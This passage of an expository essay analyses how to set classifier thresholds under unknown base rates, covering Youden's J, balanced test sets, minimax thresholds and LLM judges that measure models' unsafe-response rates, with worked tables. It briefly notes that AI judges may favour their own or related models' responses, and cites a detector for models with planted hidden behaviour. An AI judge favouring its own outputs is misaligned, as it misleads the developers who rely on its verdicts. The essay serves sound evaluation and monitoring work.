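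Accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally bad. The authors consider this assumption indefensible in many settings where accuracy is used. In prostate cancer screening, a miss may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, yet accuracy counts them equally. The AUROC avoids choosing a threshold, but for calibrated scores it amounts to an average over thresholds, weighted by how often the classifier produces each score. The weight given to a missed cancer therefore depends on the classifier's scores.

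A survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024 used a language model to identify which measures researchers report. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Measures that reward correct probabilities, such as the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), were rare at all three. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. The survey also covers only what papers report, and hospitals or companies may use other measures to set thresholds.

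Their breast cancer example shows that the choice of measure can change which model scores better. Experts disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model was adapted during training to a 2% threshold. Over all thresholds, its log loss (another measure of probability errors) was worse than the standard version's, 0.193 against 0.155. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it was better, 0.0123 against 0.0153. The comparison over the narrow range is the useful one because no doctor would wait for a risk of 50% before offering the drug.

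The critique assumes that the base rate is the same in testing and in use, and leaves cases where it changes to future work, so it supports only the part of the view about costs. The part about base rates depends on Theorem 2, which Flores and colleagues build into their measures in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, published two months later.

### The price of a wrong base rate

For two normal classes with means 0 and 2, σ = 1 and both kinds of error weighted equally, we can use the formula for the best threshold to calculate how much using the wrong base rate changes the error rates.

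| True base rate | Assumed base rate | Threshold | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.30 | 0.95% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.10 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.10 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.30 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% |

Never flagging anything would give an error rate of 1% when the base rate is 1%, and 10% when it is 10%. If the threshold is set for a base rate of 10% but the true rate is 1%, the classifier makes more errors than never flagging anything would. If the threshold is set for 1% but the true rate is 10%, the classifier lowers the error rate by only 0.9 percentage points, when 3.0 were possible.

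The rows for 50% are a good argument for trying to estimate the base rate anyway. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten still does far better than the balanced threshold. Smaller mistakes raise the error rate very little. If the true base rate is 1%, assuming 2% gives an error rate of 0.99% and assuming 0.5% gives 0.96%. A proof by Jhawar and Wang implies that the error rate in this model rises steadily as the threshold moves away from its best value in either direction, and near that value the rise is slow.

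Assuming the wrong base rate also adds fewer errors when the score is more precise. With σ = 0.5, assuming 10% when the true rate is 1% raises the error rate from 0.28% to 0.61%. That is an increase of about a third of a percentage point, compared with 1.4 points for the less precise score.

### Rare and costly events

When false alarms and misses are equally bad and the true base rate is 1%, overestimating the base rate raises the error rate more than underestimating it. Assuming 10% adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate, while assuming 0.1% adds only 0.04, because the best threshold already flags very few cases. Underestimating can do more harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

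Barnett's *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* studies this with a model of a building's sprinkler system. Sprinklers that go off without a fire do some damage, and a fire without sprinklers destroys the building. Smoke readings follow two normal curves with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the same separation as in the table above. The owner misjudges the odds of a fire by a factor of 20 in either direction, and Barnett compares the losses over a wide range of odds and costs. Underestimating the odds can be much worse than overestimating them, especially when a fire is very unlikely but disastrous.

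For example, suppose the odds of a fire are 1 to 1,000 and a missed fire is 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The required likelihood ratio is then 1,000/20,000, or 0.05, so the sprinklers should go off even on readings that are typical of clean air. At the best threshold, the expected harm from errors is equivalent to 0.82 false alarms per occasion. Overestimating the odds by a factor of 20 raises this to 0.98, while underestimating them by the same factor raises it to 3.33, an increase about 15 times as large.

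Someone who overestimates the base rate can do no worse than set the sprinklers off every time, a loss of about one false alarm per occasion. Someone who underestimates it may ignore nearly every fire, a loss of about 20. Which mistake is worse depends on the losses and the odds together, so rarity alone is no reason to lean towards flagging. Underestimating is worse when the required likelihood ratio is below 1, as it is here, overestimating is worse when it is above 1, and the two are equally bad when it is exactly 1.

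Barnett also finds that if the curves overlap heavily and the event is disastrous, acting in almost every case works well, so overestimating the odds hardly matters. As the curves separate, a wider range of thresholds works well. The model assumes the costs are known, but they are hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened. Misjudging the cost ratio by a factor of 20 would move the threshold about as far as misjudging the odds by the same factor.

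### An improvement that came from the threshold

Ignoring a change in the base rate can also mislead researchers about which model is better. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) asked language models how strongly factors such as blood sugar should affect a prediction, and used the answers to help fit simple statistical models. They tested these models on populations unlike those in the training data. The diabetes models were trained on patients aged 29 or under, of whom 21.2% had the outcome, and tested on older patients, of whom 49.5% did. For heart disease, the base rate rose from 45.9% in a Cleveland group to 53.0% in Hungarian and Swiss groups.

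At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the new method had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, than an ordinary model. The gain was 0.089 for diabetes and 0.048 for heart disease, and all eight comparisons were statistically significant. Every model, including the ordinary one, then got its own threshold, chosen only from the original population. The selected thresholds were 0.25 for diabetes and 0.33 for heart disease, and none of the eight gains remained significant. On diabetes, the new threshold raised the ordinary model's F1 by 0.166, nearly twice the new method's gain at 0.5.

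The guided models tended to produce more extreme probabilities. In a population with more positives, this brought them closer to a suitable operating point at 0.5 without making them any better at ranking patients. (The gains in log loss for heart disease, which do not depend on a cut-off, survived.)

This is strong evidence against carrying a 0.5 cut-off from one population to another, but only indirect evidence for Theorem 2, which the authors did not apply. They chose thresholds to maximise F1, not to minimise a stated cost. Still, the theorem gives a similar answer for diabetes. If costs are equal and only the base rate changes, from 21.2% to 49.5%, a probability of 0.5 among the older patients corresponds to 0.215 on the original scale, not far from the 0.25 cut-off they selected.

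### If the base rate is unknown and the scores are uncalibrated

A critic can accept all of this and still object that it is useless in practice, because the deployment base rate may be unknown and many classifiers produce scores that can't usefully be treated as probabilities.

Defenders of the view must partly concede the first point. Theorem 2 needs a value for b′ but does not supply one, and Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their framework for clinical priorities presumes a known prevalence. But someone who leaves out the base rate and keeps the balanced threshold with equal costs is still acting as if half of all cases were positive. If they know that positives are rare, a rough estimate would serve them better. They may also be able to estimate the base rate after deployment, or average the costs over a plausible range of base rates.

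Poor calibration need not prevent a good choice of threshold. Elkan discusses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that usually ranks cases correctly but whose probabilities tend to be much too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment the raw score that corresponds to the desired probability and using it as the cut-off. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* describes the common alternative of choosing the best point on the ROC curve for the given costs and using its threshold. Neither method requires the scores to resemble probabilities. For a single decision, as Flores and colleagues point out, the scores need only be right about which cases lie above the cut-off and which below. If the base rate could lie anywhere in a range, the scores must be reliable over the corresponding range of cut-offs.

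Setting the threshold from the deployment base rate does require good data near the threshold, and a small balanced test set may have almost no negatives there. In the normal example with a base rate of 1% and equal costs, the best threshold is 3.30. Of 1,000 positives in a balanced set, about 97 score above it. Of 1,000 negatives, the expected number is 0.5, which is too few to reliably tell a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. At this base rate, the higher false-positive rate would raise the error rate from 0.95% to 1.10%, which is worse than the 1% from never flagging anything. Getting about 50 negatives above the threshold would take a sample of roughly 100,000 negatives. Where positives are rare, ordinary use provides plenty of negatives, but someone still has to make sure that the high-scoring ones really are negative.

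## The view that balanced test sets and prevalence-free measures are enough

Developers often use a classifier to measure whether a new version of a model gives unsafe responses more often than the old one, without acting on any single flag. Collot and colleagues at Meta argue that for this purpose developers should choose both the classifier and its threshold by measures that the base rate does not affect. Some researchers also use these measures when they want to catch individual cases. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses Youden's J to set the threshold of a detector for AI models with planted hidden behaviour. The paper's reasons are that J works on unbalanced data, takes true negatives into account and treats both classes alike.

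### How a judge shrinks the gap between two models

Collot and colleagues call the classifier a judge. It is often a language model that reads another model's response and decides whether it breaks a rule. If a share x of a model's responses really are violations, the judge will flag a share

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x).

Now take two models whose true shares differ by Δx. The judge measures a difference of

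Δy = (TPR − FPR)·Δx = J·Δx.

For example, the company's classifier from the first section has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, so its J is 0.85. If one model breaks the rules in 2% of its responses and another in 12%, the classifier flags 6.7% of the first model's responses and 15.2% of the second's. False alarms make both figures too high, but the gap between them is 8.5 points, close to the true gap of 10. A judge with a J of 0.2 would shrink the gap to 2 points, which chance variation could easily hide. Collot and colleagues conclude that the best judge for comparing models is the one with the highest J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and which people find easier to read.

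They also object that the usual alternatives (precision, F1 and accuracy) depend on how common violations are in the test set. F1 also ignores true negatives, and both F1 and precision change if "safe" becomes the positive class, even though the judge's decisions stay the same.

Collot and colleagues use the same argument to advise developers to choose the threshold that maximises J, using labelled cases other than those that will later measure the judge's quality. They consider a balanced test set ideal but not necessary. Violations are rare and expensive to collect, and discarding safe responses to balance the set wastes labels that people have paid for.

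### A simulation with 100,000 scenarios

To test the recommendation, the group simulated a developer who has three judges and wants to rank five models by how often they break a rule. In each scenario, the group identified the judge that put the most pairs of models in the right order, then checked whether the developer would have picked that judge by its score on a labelled test set.

| Measure used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
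|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (the average of each class's F1) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking at random would succeed about a third of the time. The lead of balanced accuracy persisted when the group varied the size of the test set and the share of violations in it. As violations became rarer in the test set, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly. (For the results in the table, the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled test cases, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.)

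However, each simulated judge's TPR and FPR were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of the judges flagged safe responses more often than violations. A developer would rarely consider such a judge, and some of balanced accuracy's lead may come from avoiding them. The models' true violation rates were spread evenly between 1% and 50%, so fewer than one in five models had a rate below 10%. The group made violations rarer in the test set but did not report lowering the models' violation rates. The simulation is therefore good evidence for balanced accuracy when judges differ widely and violations are common, but much weaker evidence when the choice is between two decent judges of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses.

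### How many positives a test set needs

Collecting extra positives also makes the measured TPR more precise. If 1% of cases are positive, a developer who labels 2,000 at random will find about 20 positives. If the classifier catches 80% of positives, the standard error of the measured TPR is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points, so a measured TPR of 80% is compatible with a true one of 65% or 95%. With 1,000 positives, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, but a random sample would need about 100,000 cases to include that many.

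Medical researchers have long used the same remedy. *Binary diagnostic tests* explains that in a case-control design, they fix the numbers of sick and healthy people in advance. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) defend J as a general measure of diagnostic tests and note that researchers may recruit the two groups in any proportion.

The usefulness of a balanced test set depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The table compares two ways to use 2,000 labels to evaluate a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, when the base rate where the classifier is used is 1%.

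| Standard error, in percentage points | Random sample (20 positives, 1,980 negatives) | Balanced set (1,000 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| FPR | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| J | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Error rate in use | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The balanced set measures J about six times as precisely as the random sample does. But the random sample gives the better estimate of the error rate in use, because nearly all of those errors are false alarms and the random sample has nearly twice as many negatives. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss depends only on J, so the balanced set again gives a far better estimate.

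*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that an equal split is not always best. In a simulation that used 200 labelled cases to correct a judge's errors, the confidence intervals were shorter when the split accounted for how often the judge gave each verdict.

### How many negatives it needs

A set with 1,000 negatives is often too small to measure a low FPR. If the classifier flags none of them, its true FPR could still be about 0.3%, since a classifier with that FPR has a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,000 negatives. The difference between an FPR of 0% and 0.3% hardly matters at a base rate of 10%, but at a base rate of 0.1% and a TPR of 80%, it lowers precision from 100% to 21%.

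The next table shows how many negatives a developer needs to be 95% confident that at least half of all flags will be correct. It assumes a known TPR of 80% and no false alarms in the test.

| Base rate in use | FPR at which half of all flags are false | Negatives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 370 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 37,000 |

The number of negatives needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the target, while 1,000 positives are enough to estimate the TPR equally well at any base rate. A test set for a rare target should therefore contain many more negatives than positives, though still far fewer negatives than a random sample with as many positives. If the test produces any false alarms, the developer will need even more negatives.

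Small false-positive rates can also distort estimates of prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a labelling model with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90% will overstate the prevalence by about 90%. Roughly half of the violations it reports will be false alarms.

### What maximising J assumes

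Choosing a threshold by J means assuming a specific relation between the base rate and the costs, even though J itself does not change with the base rate.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves which cases to flag to maximise balanced accuracy. Adding a score to the flagged set raises the TPR by that score's probability among positives and the FPR by its probability among negatives, so balanced accuracy rises by half the difference. It is therefore highest when every score that is more probable among positives than among negatives is flagged, that is, every score with a likelihood ratio above 1.

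By the likelihood-ratio rule, a cut-off of 1 has the lowest expected cost only if

πC_FN = (1 − π)C_FP.

Using an uncorrected classifier trained on balanced data also means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 1%, and 999 times as bad when it is 0.1%. The error rate on a balanced set is (1 − J)/2, so the threshold that minimises errors there also maximises J. A developer who chooses the threshold in either way and considers both kinds of error equally bad has assumed a base rate of 50%.

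The assumption also shows in the cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy, which is π when the probabilities are calibrated. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues credit this result to Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*. For accuracy the best cut-off is always 50%, and for F1 it is half of the highest F1 that any classifier could reach.

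In *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, Menon and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two simple methods approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow. The first estimates each case's probability of being positive and uses the share of positives in the data as the cut-off. The second trains the classifier with equal total weight on each class. These results are useful to anyone who wants to maximise balanced accuracy, but they don't show that it is the right measure to maximise.

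Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the objection in a medical setting. Youden wrote in 1950 that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits shows that this is true only if half of the people tested are sick. In his invented example, a test has three possible cut-offs, with the same sensitivity and specificity in two populations. If both errors are equally bad, the highest cut-off is best where 25% of people are sick, and the middle one is best where 75% are. Maximizing J gives the middle cut-off in both, which amounts to counting a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first population and a third as bad in the second. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who cares more about a missed lung cancer in one sex than in the other simply because the disease is more common in men.

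Researchers who choose thresholds by balanced accuracy sometimes mention costs but leave out the base rate. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tests 99 thresholds for each detector and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy on validation data. The paper acknowledges that this treats catching AI images and clearing human ones as equally important, and that the right threshold may depend on the costs of the errors. In an art competition where 1% of entries are AI-generated, the chosen threshold would suit a jury that considered one missed AI image as bad as 99 false accusations, but most juries would probably consider a false accusation worse than a miss.

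### Comparing two judges on an ROC plot

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, offer a way to see these assumptions on a plot of TPR against FPR. All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, which they call an iso-performance line. Its slope is the likelihood ratio that the rule requires, (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN). Lines nearer the upper left corner have lower expected costs, so the best classifier is on the line nearest that corner. In their example, negatives outnumber positives by 5 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, and the best classifier tends to be one that flags few cases. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a classifier that flags many cases is likely to be better. Choosing a classifier by J always means using lines with a slope of 1, parallel to the diagonal that represents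 guessing.

Collot and colleagues provide a good test case. Two judges label the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Caught | False alarms | Correctly passed | Missed | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 784 | 20 | 75.9% | 14.5% | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 848 | 36 | 56.6% | 7.5% | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on F1, macro-F1 and accuracy, but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, and the paper describes judge A as the correct choice. For flagging individual responses, judge A is better only if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

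On the ROC plot, the line from B to A has a slope of 2.76. A is the better judge when the iso-performance lines are flatter than that, and B is better when they are steeper. At a base rate of 1%, A is better only if a miss is at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Each choice, including flagging nothing and flagging everything, is best at the following cost ratios (C_FN / C_FP).

| Base rate | Flag nothing | Judge B | Judge A | Flag everything |
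|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 3.5 | above 3.5 |
| 8.3% | below 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 4 to 39 | above 39 |
| 1% | below 13 | 13 to 36 | 36 to 351 | above 351 |
| 0.1% | below 133 | 133 to 362 | 362 to 3,545 | above 3,545 |

If both errors are equally bad, A is the best choice at a base rate of 50%. At the 8.3% of the test set, it would be better to use neither judge, since flagging nothing makes 83 errors while B makes 105 and A makes 153. Provost and Fawcett would keep both judges, because each is the best option under some conditions, and choose between them once the base rate and costs are known. (If the judges produce scores, it would also be worth checking whether A with a higher threshold beats B.)

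The comparison in the example also relies on few violations. The difference in J is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the two judges' results are treated as independent, so A's lead could be partly luck. A balanced set with the same number of responses would halve the standard error.

### Do higher values of J make it easier to compare models?

These objections concern flagging, whereas Collot and colleagues recommend J for comparing models. Their formula gives the size of the measured difference between two models. But it leaves out how much the measured rates vary by chance, which also affects whether a developer can detect that difference.

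The following calculation is not in their paper. If a judge flags a share q of a model's responses, the standard deviation of a single verdict is √[q(1 − q)], and the standard error of the flagged share over n responses is this figure divided by √n. For small differences between models, the judge that needs the fewest responses is therefore the one with the highest value of

J / √[q(1 − q)].

At a prevalence of 8.3%, this ratio is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so A is slightly better. At 1%, it is 1.71 for A and 1.81 for B. The order changes at a prevalence of about 7%, and B is better below that. When violations are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and A's extra false alarms add more noise than its extra catches add signal.

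The practical difference between judges A and B is modest. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 1% of responses and another in 2%, and the developer wants the measured gap to equal two standard errors. That takes about 27,700 responses from each model with judge A and 25,100 with judge B. With a perfect judge, it would take about 1,200, so for rare violations a judge with a much lower false positive rate would help far more than switching from A to B.

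The paper's other example is less favourable to J. Judge A catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of safe responses, while judge B catches 20% and flags no safe responses. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, with a J of 0.225 against 0.20, and the paper again calls this ranking correct. But at the test set's prevalence of 20%, the ratio is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B. Detecting the same small difference would therefore take about a third more responses with A than with B, and B has the higher ratio at any prevalence up to about 60%.

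This ratio is closely related to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between a classifier's verdicts and the true classes. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π)] / √[q(1 − q)].

The first square root is the same for every judge at a given prevalence, so the MCC and the ratio rank judges in the same order. But the MCC must be calculated at the right prevalence. Chicco and colleagues point out that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary, for instance when it depends on how many healthy controls a medical study recruited. A developer can measure the TPR and FPR on any available test set, then calculate the MCC at the prevalence expected in the models.

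Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a high J also does not protect against a judge that treats models differently. Judges may favour their own responses or those of related models. Suppose judge A's FPR is 14.5% for one model and 16.5% for another, and both break the rules in 1% of responses. The measured rates will differ by about 2 points, as much as if the second model's true violation rate were 3 points higher. Collecting more responses would only make the developer more confident in the false conclusion that the second model breaks the rules more often.

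### When J is a sound choice

If one classifier has both a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another, it is better at every base rate and cost ratio. Choosing the classifier with the higher J is then correct.

J can also suit a decision where the relative harms of misses and false alarms happen to offset the base rate. Smits gives the example of a health system that screens a population in which few people are sick. A positive result only sends someone to a doctor, so a miss may be far worse than a false alarm. Where most patients are sick, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, and false alarms become the greater worry. Similarly, if the company considers a missed unsafe transcript as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the threshold that maximises J is almost exactly the best one at its base rate of 0.1%.

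Even then, precision can be low. Silveira and colleagues describe an HIV test with a J of 0.98. In a population where 0.24% of people have HIV, only about 14% of those who test positive are infected.

Smits argues that developers don't need to choose a cut-off early in a test's development, when nobody knows the prevalence or how serious each kind of error is. They can compare versions by the AUROC and set the threshold later. This approach does not help a company that must start flagging transcripts before it knows how many are unsafe.

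## The view that a threshold can be chosen without knowing the base rate

A company that must start flagging transcripts before it knows how many are unsafe still has to choose a threshold. It can guard against the worst base rate that could occur, average over the base rates it finds plausible, or cap the share of safe transcripts it flags.

### Guarding against the worst base rate

For a fixed threshold, the expected cost per case is

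π·C_FN·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·C_FP·FPR.

Under base-rate shift, the TPR and FPR do not change with π, so a plot of this cost against π is a straight line. It runs from C_FP·FPR at π = 0, where no case is positive, to C_FN·(1 − TPR) at π = 1, where every case is positive. Unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one of the ends.

Raising the threshold lowers the left end of the line and lifts the right end. The worst-case cost is therefore lowest when the two ends are level:

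C_FP·FPR = C_FN·(1 − TPR).

The expected cost is then the same at every base rate. This threshold is called the minimax threshold because it minimises the maximum expected cost. The resulting test is also called an equaliser rule, as in *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems*. The company's classifier has an FPR of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. If both errors are equally bad, its minimax threshold is the point where the two rates are equal, which is somewhat lower than the present threshold.

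*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes the geometry behind this. If someone knew the base rate and always used the best threshold for it, their cost plotted against the base rate would be a curve that starts at 0, rises to a peak and returns to 0. The cost of a fixed threshold is a straight line that touches this curve at the base rate for which the threshold is best, and lies above it elsewhere. The minimax threshold gives a flat line that touches the curve at its peak, so it is the best threshold for the base rate at which even a well-informed user would do worst. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) treats the problem as a choice of which base rate to assume when the true one may be different.

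For two normal classes with equal spread and equal misclassification costs, the lowest achievable error rate peaks at a base rate of 50%. The minimax threshold is then the midpoint between the two means, which is also the threshold that minimises errors on a balanced test set. This is the best argument that balanced test sets lead to robust thresholds, because in this symmetric case the threshold they select also minimises the worst-case error rate across all base rates.

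However, this guarantee can be very weak. With means 0 and 2 and σ = 1, the balanced threshold guarantees an error rate of 15.9%, while a threshold chosen for the base rate can achieve 0.95% when the base rate is 1% and about 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

Minimising the largest excess over the lowest attainable loss may seem less pessimistic than minimising the largest loss, but it gives the same threshold when the base rate can be anything from 0 to 1. The curve of lowest attainable loss bulges upwards, so the gap between it and the straight line for a fixed threshold is widest at a base rate of 0 or 1, where the lowest attainable loss is 0 and the excess is the whole loss.

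Knowing an upper limit on the base rate helps much more. If the company is sure that at most 1% of transcripts are unsafe, the worst case is a base rate of 1%. The minimax threshold for that range is therefore the best threshold for 1%, which is 3.30, and the worst-case error rate falls from 15.9% to 0.95%. Choosing this threshold requires knowing a limit on the base rate, though not its exact value.

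The unrestricted minimax threshold can be close to useless when misses and false alarms are not equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that makes expected loss the same at every base rate is −1.13, and it flags 87% of safe transcripts. The lowest achievable loss peaks at a base rate of 6.6%. At the company's actual base rate of 0.1%, the minimax threshold produces a loss equivalent to 0.87 false alarms per transcript, compared with 0.32 for the best threshold, which is almost exactly 1. The minimax threshold also no longer matches the one a balanced set would select, which is −2.45 with the same error weights.

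The costs may be uncertain too. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* warns that the geometric method does not carry over directly to that problem. The shares of the two classes must add up to one, while the two costs can vary independently.

### When the classes are not mirror images

Even with equal costs, the balanced-set threshold and the minimax threshold coincide only if the two classes have matching shapes. Suppose negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and every case above a single cut-off is classified as positive. The minimax threshold is 0.67, where the FPR and the miss rate are both 25%. The threshold with the fewest errors on a balanced set is 1.24, where the FPR is 11% and the miss rate is 35%.

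On the balanced set, 1.24 is slightly better, with an average error rate of 23%. But its error rate varies from 11% in a population without positives to 35% in one that consists entirely of positives. A developer who chose it for its robustness to the base rate would have a worst case ten points higher than necessary. (If the developer knows that positives are rare, 1.24 is the better of the two, and a higher threshold would be better still.)

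*DRoP* (2024), a paper about discarding training data without harming the worst-served class, gives a more general result. For normal scores and under certain conditions, the threshold that minimises errors also equalises the two error rates if each class's share of the data is proportional to its standard deviation. In this example, two-thirds of the cases would have to be positive. A developer does not need to build such a set, though, and can find the minimax threshold on any labelled data by looking for the point where C_FP·FPR equals C_FN·(1 − TPR).

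### Averaging over beliefs about the base rate

The minimax threshold doesn't depend on how plausible each base rate is. One alternative is to choose a probability distribution over π and minimise the average cost. For a fixed threshold, the cost is a linear function of π, so its average depends only on the mean of π, and the best threshold is the one for that mean. Someone who is certain that 1% of transcripts are unsafe should use the same threshold as someone who thinks that 0% and 2% are equally likely.

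A uniform belief about the base rate between 0 and 1 has a mean of 50%, so it leads to the same threshold as a balanced test set with the same costs. This belief is a strong claim, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It gives a 50% probability that most transcripts are unsafe and only a 1% probability that fewer than one in a hundred are.

If the base rate could be anywhere within several orders of magnitude, it is usually more reasonable to assume a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten the same probability. Between 0.001% and 1%, this distribution has a mean of (1% − 0.001%)/ln 1,000, or 0.14%, and a median of only 0.03%. The mean is the right figure to use, because populations with high base rates contain most of the positives that a threshold could miss.

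The next table shows the results of several policies under this log-uniform belief. Misses are 100 times as bad as false alarms, and the scores are normally distributed with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Policy | Threshold | Average cost per 1,000 transcripts, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean, 0.14% | 1.97 | 95 |
| Use the median, 0.03% | 2.73 | 114 |
| Flag nothing | none | 145 |
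| Maximise Youden's J | 1.00 | 181 |
| Use 50%, the mean of a uniform belief | −1.30 | 902 |

A person who uses a typical base rate instead of the mean loses about 20%. Thresholds based on Youden's J or on a uniform belief about the base rate are worse than having no classifier.

The mean depends mostly on the top of the range. Raising the top from 1% to 10% increases the mean from 0.14% to 1.1%, while lowering the bottom from 0.001% to 0.0001% only reduces it to 0.11%. A company with limited time should therefore focus on estimating how high the base rate could plausibly be.

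The argument also assumes that the company wants to minimize expected cost. If twice as many missed cases in a month would be more than twice as bad, the spread of its beliefs about the base rate matters as well as the mean.

### When the threshold will follow the base rate

The spread of base rates also matters if the company expects to learn the base rate in each place where it uses the classifier and adjust the threshold to match. Its loss then follows the curve of lowest attainable loss instead of a straight line. Suppose base rates range from 0.1% to 10%, spread evenly in log-odds, and misses are again 100 times as bad as false alarms. With the best fixed threshold, the average loss per case is equivalent to about 0.45 false alarms. Adapting the threshold to each base rate reduces this by nearly a quarter, to about 0.34.

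In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues use this kind of average to evaluate classifiers. An expert names the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. At each prevalence in between, the method corrects the classifier's probabilities for that prevalence, applies the cut-off that the costs imply, and adds up the value of the correct decisions. It then averages the results evenly over the log-odds of the prevalence. The researchers chose log-odds because a condition's prevalence can differ by orders of magnitude between populations.

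As prevalence rises, each patient's classification switches from negative to positive at a single point. The average depends only on where that point is, so analysts don't need to repeat the calculation for thousands of prevalences. If the point is outside the expert's range, the patient gets the same classification throughout the range, and the formula uses the nearest end of the range instead. This gives a short logarithmic expression for each patient. Analysts can average these values and resample them to obtain confidence intervals.

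This average becomes the ordinary log loss when costs are equal and prevalence has no limits. Comparing models by log loss therefore gives weight to prevalences that will never occur in any clinic, and Flores and colleagues consider the range too broad to be clinically useful.

They illustrate the method with predictions of in-hospital death for intensive-care patients. The scores had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But when both groups were compared at the same death rate, decisions were consistently worse for African American patients because their predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated. The public data contain too few patients to show that this holds more widely.

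A hospital that will later know its own prevalence can use the method to choose which classifier to buy, but a company that never learns its prevalence cannot use it to set a threshold.

### Capping the false-positive rate

Neyman and Pearson's approach requires neither beliefs about π nor a cost ratio. One fixes the highest acceptable FPR, α, and catches as many positives as possible within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution: among all rules with an FPR of at most α, the one with the highest TPR flags the cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant k, where k makes the FPR equal to α. (If many cases have a likelihood ratio of exactly k, the rule may have to flag a random fraction of them.)

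This is because any other rule with the same FPR must leave some cases with likelihood ratios above k unflagged and flag some with ratios below k instead. The unflagged cases would have added more than k points of TPR per point of FPR, while the cases that replace them add less than k, so the rule's TPR is lower.

When a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, the rule is a single threshold, and finding it requires only negatives. If the scores of negatives are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 1% cap on the false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 and a 0.1% cap puts it at 3.09, whatever the positives score. This helps when there are many safe transcripts and few unsafe ones. The scores of the positives affect only the share of positives that the classifier catches. If they are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, it catches 37% with the first cap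 and 14% with the second.

| Cap on FPR | Base rate | Flags per million cases | Precision | Cost ratio for which the threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 46,200 | 81% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 13,600 | 27% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,400 | 3.6% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14,700 | 94% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,400 | 58% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 12% | 15 |

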